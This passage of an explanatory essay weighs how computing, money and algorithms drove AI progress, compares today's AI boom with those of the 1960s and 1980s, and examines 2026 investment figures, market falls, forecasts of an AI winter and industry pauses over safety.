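This happens when the two error curves fall at different rates. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls as C^(−a) for the LSTM and as C^(−b) for the transformer, with *b* larger than *a*. The LSTM then needs computing proportional to C^(b/a) to match a transformer trained with *C*, so the transformer's advantage grows as

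advantage ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If *b* is 20 per cent larger than *a*, every tenfold increase in computing multiplies the advantage by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Most of the other improvements Gundlach's group tested, such as a newer way of adjusting the weights, helped by about the same factor at every scale. Taking scale into account, the group could explain a total gain of roughly 7,000-fold.

The transformer would have been a modest improvement without larger budgets, which would themselves have bought less without the transformer. A researcher with one graphics card therefore gained much less from that decade's algorithms than OpenAI did, and nobody can cleanly divide progress between algorithms and money.

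*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with an extreme case. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms, and let capability be *T* × *A* as long as *A* is smaller than *T*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, capability stays at *T* × *T* until training compute increases. In this case, even a sudden leap in algorithms would have little effect on a developer with fixed compute.

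Subject to that warning, recent progress can be roughly divided among money, algorithms and chips. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, computing per dollar 1.49-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, then effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, money accounts for 46 per cent of this growth, algorithms for 40 per cent and chips for 15 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows 6-fold a year, algorithms' share rises to 52 per cent and money's falls to 36 per cent.

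Benchmark scores suggest that algorithms contributed less. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compared models from many developers and attributed most of the progress at the frontier to computing. Computing at the frontier had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry had made training 7.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, those improvements contributed 19 per cent of the combined gain. The study also found that smaller models benefited most from better methods, and that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the computing they needed to reach a given capability. Much of algorithmic progress may therefore consist of methods that one company has and others do not.

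### Computing's share in chess, Go and weather forecasting

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson and colleagues related performance to computing power in five fields outside language models: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement, depending on the field.

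They also found that steady gains required exponential growth in computing:

performance = a + b × log(computing)

Each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount, *b* points, to performance. Economists usually assume a power law, in which each tenfold increase multiplies output by the same factor. Moore's law made it easy to overlook how much computing steady gains required, because users got exponentially more of it every decade for about the same money.

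These percentages may overstate the contribution of computing power. Computing power and software both improved year after year, so a statistical fit can attribute some of the gains from better software to computing power. In Hippke's chess experiments, which changed hardware and software separately, hardware's share between 2013 and 2021 was 23 to 50 per cent. Grace's range of half to two thirds lies between the two sets of results. In all of these studies, hardware and algorithms each have a substantial share.

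### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use more and more computing eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a wide margin. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to program human knowledge into their systems, and in each field search or learning on faster machines overtook that approach. The lesson is bitter because adding human knowledge usually helps at first and is more satisfying to the researcher.

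Days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems had also needed a great deal of human ingenuity. For example, people designed convolutional networks to treat an object as the same when it moves across the picture. He also objected to how much data and electricity learning systems use, and pointed out that Moore's law was slowing and Dennard scaling had ended. In his view, a fair comparison has to count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

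The evidence from language models mostly supports Sutton. The frontier advanced mainly through more computing, and the most important new algorithm of the period was the kind he recommended, one whose advantage grows with computing. The efficiency studies support Brooks on a narrower point, since the improvements that made training about three times as efficient each year came from people rather than faster chips.

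Brooks's example of the convolutional network now supports Sutton's view better than Brooks's own. In 2020, researchers at Google trained a transformer on images, with very little built-in knowledge of their structure. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet, but matched or beat them when first trained on about 300 million images. The built-in knowledge became less valuable as data and computing became plentiful.

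Sutton's prediction has held up better than his explanation, which attributed the pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computing. Since he wrote, most of the growth in training compute has come from larger budgets, which cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Brooks was right that ordinary processors were improving more slowly, although specialised AI chips have so far avoided much of that slowdown.

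The lesson is also hard to apply in advance, because it can't be used to predict which general methods will succeed or when. The General Problem Solver was a general method, but faster computers did not make it succeed. Neural networks were general too, but enough data and fast enough hardware only became available more than twenty years after LeCun's first digit reader. In 1980, DEC needed a way to configure its computers, and hand-written rules provided one, whereas waiting for learning methods to catch up would have taken decades.

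## Whether the present boom differs in kind from the earlier ones

Many people argue that AI's promoters promised too much in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, so today's claims are probably too high as well. Muehlhauser, who met this argument while studying AI forecasts for a grant-making group, tested its historical premise in a 2016 study. He read several histories of the field, tracked down the original text of many forecasts, and asked what he would have believed at the time.

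### Two booms with different promises

Muehlhauser concluded that people made different promises in the two booms. Forecasts of general machine intelligence peaked between 1956 and 1973. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was, and few experts still discussed general machine intelligence as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that could do one job for a paying customer.

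Muehlhauser's evidence includes a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, of which only three date from 1971 to 1992. Two were by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power towards an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. The press was only slightly more excited. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by ranking machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, but was mostly about how hard it was to get even narrow programs to work. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, and the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project, who hoped to achieve AI by 1992, do not fit his account well.

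Today's companies make both kinds of promise. They sell tools, and some of their leaders also predict when general intelligence will arrive. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) reports that in 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it within four or five years, and that Elon Musk replied with a year or two. Haigh compares these forecasts with Simon's of 1960, though he gives Simon's timescale as ten years when it was twenty. The period Musk gave has more or less passed, and experts still disagree about whether any system qualifies. The only real precedent for such forecasts is the boom of the 1960s, and for the commercial promises it is the boom of the 1980s.

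Even in the 1960s, the optimists did not persuade everyone. At a 1961 panel discussion, John McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false", because it depended on computers staying as they were. Marvin Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. In 1966, Pierce approved the report that ended most American funding for machine translation.

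Muehlhauser guesses that he would have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly with them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks his views would have been closer to those of Pierce and Shannon. He admits that hindsight may make him overrate his own judgment. But if he is right, a careful outsider could have judged the claims of the 1960s by looking at what the programs did, even without an earlier boom for comparison.

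### How little a few cycles can prove

Suppose every boom has the same unknown chance *p* of ending in disappointment, independently of the others. The chance of two disappointments in a row is then *p*², which is a quarter even if *p* is only one half. The usual statistical standard rejects a value of *p* if it would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time. By that standard, two disappointments in a row rule out only values below 0.22, and three rule out values below 0.37.

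Historians don't agree on the number of past cycles either. In his columns for Communications of the ACM, Haigh recognises only one AI winter. The deep-learning boom that began in 2012 grew into the present one without a general collapse, so people seldom list it as a separate cycle. If it counts as one, two of the three past booms ended in disappointment. People tend to remember a boom as a cycle because it ended badly, which makes almost any list of past cycles look worse than a complete record would.

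The published forecasts are no better as a sample. Of the 65 in the collection, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Counting them as 65 independent opinions would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Two busts are still a reason for some suspicion. After seeing them, someone who began with no idea how likely a boom is to end in disappointment, and treated every probability as equally likely, should put the chance of a third disappointment at 75 per cent. But that figure assumes the booms are alike, which is the point in dispute. It is more useful to ask whether the specific weaknesses of the earlier booms are still present.

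### Four tests

| Question | 1960s | 1980s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does more computing bring predictable gains? | In chess, slowly; elsewhere very little | Hardly, since people had to write the rules | Yes for error on text, less reliably for particular tasks |
| Does one method work across many tasks? | One search procedure, but new tables for each subject | One inference engine, but new rules for each customer | One trained model covers many subjects |
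| Who pays? | Mostly military sponsors | Governments, investors and some customers | Customers, plus investors and lenders who fund much of the expansion |
| Do systems work outside demonstrations? | Rarely | Some did, at a high cost in upkeep | Very widely, with errors that are hard to foresee |

The present boom differs greatly from the earlier ones in how much researchers can gain from faster computers. Expert systems had nothing like the scaling laws of language models. Early researchers could do little with more speed when they got it, so Haigh's comparison of the two eras understates the change when it lists a need for the fastest computers as a shared feature.

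Chess programs also improved steadily with speed, but this led to very little outside chess. Whether a method is useful in many fields therefore matters more than whether it improves with speed. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) explains that acquiring knowledge was the main cost of an expert system, so customers wanted finished products for their own trade, and companies selling empty shells had no lasting business. A language model already contains a vast amount of knowledge. Much of it is unchecked, and nobody can easily inspect it, but a hospital and a law firm can start from the same model.

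Haigh objects that "AI" is a label for an arbitrary collection of technologies, now as in the past, and that chatbots are becoming front ends for other kinds of program, such as engines that solve mathematical problems. He is right about the label, since the game-playing AlphaGo and a chatbot have little in common beyond neural networks. But to move MYCIN from blood infections to another subject, engineers had to remove its medical rules, leaving a shell called EMYCIN, and write new ones. The same language model can answer questions on law and medicine and also write programs. Even when it passes some of the harder work to other software, it does much more of the job than EMYCIN did.

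### Paying customers and hopeful investors

Corporate adoption of AI was also widespread in the last boom, so it does not set the present one apart. Nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group in the 1980s, according to the textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and estimated its savings at $10 million a year. That averages $100,000 a year for each system in use, which is a reasonable return on a small program but too little to sustain an industry.

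Customers now spend far more on AI than they did in earlier booms. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, more than half of the Fortune 500 had each brought the company at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than a tenth, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Lisp machine sales in 1986, at the height of the last boom, were about $590 million in 2025 dollars. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 alone were nearly 30 times that.

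But revenue from customers doesn't yet cover the cost of the expansion. Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on computing and infrastructure, about $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Fakti.bg's *A Financial AI Apocalypse Is Looming* (2026), an opinion column, reports that it had revenue of about $13 billion and an operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025. OpenAI's total loss is still growing, but the column reports that its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.09 in the third.

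Investors are therefore betting on revenue that does not exist yet, as the backers of Symbolics and Teknowledge did. Unlike those backers, or ARPA in the 1960s, they can already see a large and fast-growing business.

### Reliability outside the demonstration

Haigh recalls that his computer science courses in the early 1990s all used toy-sized exercises. He later realised that the database techniques he had practised were small versions of methods that worked on real problems, while the search techniques from his AI classes would have failed on real ones.

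Present systems pass this test in that millions of people use them every day. Sceptics reply that widespread use doesn't show the systems are reliable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field's claims, has long argued that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data. Haigh tried something similar with the Monty Hall problem. In this game-show puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host then opens another door to show a goat, and switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds.

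ChatGPT explained the standard version of the Monty Hall problem correctly. Haigh then changed a word or two so that switching doors no longer helped. In one version the host revealed the car, and in another the contestant wanted to win a goat. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six versions, with justifications that contradicted themselves from one sentence to the next. It had evidently learned the usual answer to the puzzle, and a sceptic may fairly wonder how many good examination results also come from learned answers.

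Haigh published this in February 2025, and six variants of one puzzle are a small test. Claude Opus 4.6 later rebuilt a 16,000-line biology package. That is hard to explain as repeating a familiar answer, because fluent nonsense is unlikely to produce the right output in a program that long. Marcus's objection is stronger for work that nobody can check automatically.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the system gets each step right with probability *p*. The chance of finishing the job correctly is

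*p*^100

If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is 90 per cent. This calculation supports both sides of the debate over whether the present boom is different. It explains how a model can impress in short demonstrations and disappoint in long jobs, and why a small improvement per step can suddenly make a system useful. Real systems can correct some of their own mistakes, which makes long jobs easier than the formula suggests.

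Anthropic lists reliability among its business risks. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) highlights the company's warnings in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with AI agents, and that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it. Expert systems were easier to check in one respect, because their owners could print out the rules behind a bad decision.

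### LeCun's objection and the record of cautious forecasts

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks whose digit readers helped to found the field, has a different complaint. Haigh quotes him as saying that large language models are "not a path toward human-level intelligence". LeCun rejects the idea that predicting text is the key to such intelligence. He is criticizing one training method, not machine learning in general.

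Defenders of the present approach can answer that reasoning models do not learn only by predicting text. No one knows whether their extra training is enough to reach human-level intelligence. If LeCun is right, the dated forecasts of Altman and others will fail much as Simon's did. The commercial boom could still survive. Dictation software sold well in 1997 without any claim to general intelligence, and customers who pay for programs and documents today seldom ask whether the system that wrote them has it.

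People have also underestimated AI in recent years, which happened less often in the earlier booms. Haigh himself writes that neural networks "exceeded expectations in one application after another" during the 2010s. In early 2025 he thought language models had so far proved useful as productivity aids mostly for completing code. Within two years, coding tools had helped make Anthropic one of the fastest-growing companies in history. In 2023 Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, called it "staggering" that OpenAI reportedly expected $1 billion of revenue in 2024. Its revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. Tests such as MMLU also became too easy for AI models within a few years.

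This weakens the claim that people in the field always err in the same direction, but it doesn't make the boldest forecasts more likely to be right.

### Small effects on profits

If the tools are so good, the companies that use them should be earning more. Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. He does not explain how the project defined failure, and pilots of any new technology often fail, so the figure deserves some caution. It is also hard to reconcile with the rapid growth in corporate spending, unless many companies are buying tools before they know whether the tools will be profitable. That is possible, since companies did the same with expert systems.

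Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, writes that many customers have set tighter limits on AI spending or switched some work to cheaper Chinese models. He repeats a report that one company spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, some investors doubt that Anthropic's growth can continue while open models offer the same kind of tool for less. Cheaper rivals would hurt Anthropic's profits, but they would help its customers and would not harm the technology.

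Senator also offers an explanation from the 1980s for why good tools may have little effect on the work people finish. Expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job. A program that solved medical diagnosis did not save doctors much time, because diagnosis takes up little of their day.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose that writing code takes 30 per cent of the time needed to release a new product, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. Doubling the speed of coding then cuts the total time by 15 per cent, and even instantaneous coding would cut it by only 30 per cent. Programmers could truthfully report enormous gains while their employers saw modest ones. But this limit applies only while AI is confined to one part of the job, and developers now aim their agents at testing and planning too, whereas expert systems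 could not be extended beyond their narrow tasks in this way.

### Why a market crash is not a technical stall

A financial crash is a fall in what investors will pay for shares and debt, while a technical stall is when systems stop getting better or more useful. Both happened in the bust of the late 1980s, when expert systems were disappointing their users while the companies were failing, but other technologies have gone through a crash without a stall.

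European investors put far too much money into American railways in the nineteenth century, and J.P. Morgan built his fortune in the 1880s by buying up struggling lines cheaply, but the trains still transformed the country. Cisco, which makes internet equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its sales and profits are higher today, but Haigh noted in 2025 that it had dropped out of the top 50. Haigh expects investors in AI to be disappointed even if the technology lives up to its promises. Martin similarly argues in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* that AI clearly works, but that the internet did too and still crashed the markets.

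The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 looks much more like a crash than a stall. According to a broker's note of 27 November, summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026), the American index of chip makers was 40.1 per cent below its peak for the year and South Korea's main index was 48.5 per cent below. The broader American market had lost 8.1 per cent. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 was about 17 per cent below its October record.

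Meanwhile Nvidia's revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, and analysts were still raising their earnings forecasts for chip makers. Nvidia's shares traded at about 13 times expected earnings, the lowest ratio in five years. A share price is the expected earnings per share multiplied by this ratio, so a fall in the ratio from 20 to 13 would cut the price by 35 per cent even if expected earnings stayed the same. The broker blamed higher interest rates, local opposition to data centres and weak financing for the fall. In the November elections, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

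Nvidia's strong sales are not fully independent evidence of demand, because suppliers are financing some of their own customers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio intended for OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia would both owe the money and lose a customer. Martin reports that the Bank for International Settlements found that more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms.

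The weakest borrowers already show signs of distress. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) reports that the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, passed 16 per cent in October. It cites an estimate that the company has a nearly 63 per cent chance of defaulting within five years. Larger firms are also borrowing much more, though this does not mean they will struggle to repay. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle issued about $194 billion of bonds between January and early July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says 'We're in a Bubble'* (2026).

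Optimists point out that much of the optical fibre laid in the 1990s had no users at first, whereas AI computers are busy. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, argued this in a March interview cited in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). The difference is real, but a company can keep the computers it rents busy and still lose money. OpenAI, for example, has busy computers and still makes heavy losses.

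The four largest cloud companies plan to spend $730 billion on their building programme in 2026. If that money buys assets that last six years on average, the companies will need roughly $122 billion of revenue a year to cover the assets' loss of value. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rates. The cloud companies may still make money, because they have many other customers and use some of the equipment for their own search engines and advertising. But the $122 billion covers only one year's building and leaves out electricity, staff and interest.

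AI computers also lose their value faster than railway track or fibre. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, a chip left idle for five years would compete with new ones that offer more than seven times as much computing for the same money. An investor who took over failed AI companies, as J.P. Morgan took over bankrupt railways, would mostly be buying buildings and power connections.

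### How a crash could slow the technology

The present boom is more vulnerable to a loss of investment than the earlier ones were. The AI winters had little visible effect on training compute, but larger budgets now account for most of its growth, so a funding crash would directly set back research.

Effective compute has recently been rising about 16-fold a year. If budgets stopped growing, cheaper computing (1.49-fold a year) and better algorithms (3-fold) would still raise it about 4.5-fold a year. If budgets fell by half in a single year, it would still rise about 2.2-fold that year.

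These last two figures are probably too high, because chip makers and researchers depend on the same money. A developer that cannot afford experiments will find fewer improvements to its algorithms. Even so, a severe crash seems more likely to slow AI than to stop it. Cheaper computing did not protect the makers of expert systems in the same way.

### Forecasts of a new winter

To make predictions of an AI winter testable, Grunewald defined one in 2023 as a fall of at least 50 per cent in yearly global investment in AI. He put the chance of one by 2030 at 5 per cent. He thought the most likely cause would be AI no longer becoming more useful and therefore more profitable, which he did not expect. He also listed strict regulation, a spectacular accident, a war between great powers and a deep recession as possible causes.

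The definition is clear, but it gives some odd results. Grunewald noted that corporate investment in AI seems to have fallen by 49 per cent from 2014 to 2015, during the rise of deep learning, when hardly anybody spoke of a winter. One or two large acquisitions can change such a total substantially. The definition also ignores the level from which investment falls. Half of the $581.7 billion that Stanford HAI counted for 2025 would still exceed the 2024 total, which Senator gives as $252 billion.

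A tracking website that Minevich cites puts global AI funding at $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, a fall of 57 per cent over the period. But Grunewald's definition concerns whole years. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about $599 billion. A full year at the third-quarter rate would bring in $413 billion, or 31 per cent less. To meet the definition in 2027, funding would then have to average less than $75 billion a quarter.

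The first quarter was also unusual because OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round in March. If the tracker counted the whole round in that quarter, the rest of the industry raised about $117 billion, not much more than in the third quarter.

More recent forecasts mostly concern budgets and do not give a probability that could replace Grunewald's. The November broker's note forecasts that capital expenditure at the four largest American cloud companies will rise 28 per cent in 2027, to $935 billion. Minevich expects many distressed and underused data centres between 2028 and 2031, though he remains optimistic about AI itself. The two forecasts are compatible, because the large cloud companies have other income while the smaller builders depend on borrowing.

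Grunewald's estimate of 5 per cent now looks somewhat low, because yearly investment has grown so large, and so dependent on borrowing, that it could halve while the technology continued to improve. It is less clear that this should be called a winter. In the 1990s money and interest declined together, and it is hard to imagine interest in AI falling by much while hundreds of millions of people use it.

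### Slowing down over safety

A developer can also cut back because a system does too much, which never happened in the earlier booms. ALPAC, Lighthill and DARPA's managers withdrew money, or advised others to, because they thought the programs had achieved too little. Sponsors made those decisions, and the researchers objected.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and other industry leaders agreed. OpenAI paused some of its training over safety in August and September. AI and chip shares fell around the world in response to Amodei's call, although Investing News Network reports that chip shares recovered within about a week. When Anthropic sold its shares in November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control.

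Sceptics reply that such warnings also serve as advertising. Haigh calls them "critihype", a term borrowed from Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology. A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. This criticism works better against an open letter, which people can sign without giving anything up, than against a halted training run. A developer that halts training keeps paying for its computers and gives its rivals time to catch up. A pause is therefore good evidence that managers believe their systems are hard to control, but weaker evidence that they are right.

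Anthropic's promise will also be expensive to keep. The company owes $70 billion over the next year whether or not it trains anything, and some AI safety campaigners already accuse it of abandoning its commitments by going public. Long pauses could eventually halve investment, which would meet Grunewald's definition of a winter. The cause would be AI too capable for its safeguards, not the disappointing results of Lighthill's day. A developer could resume training once it had better safeguards, whereas British AI had to wait almost a decade for its funders to regain confidence.
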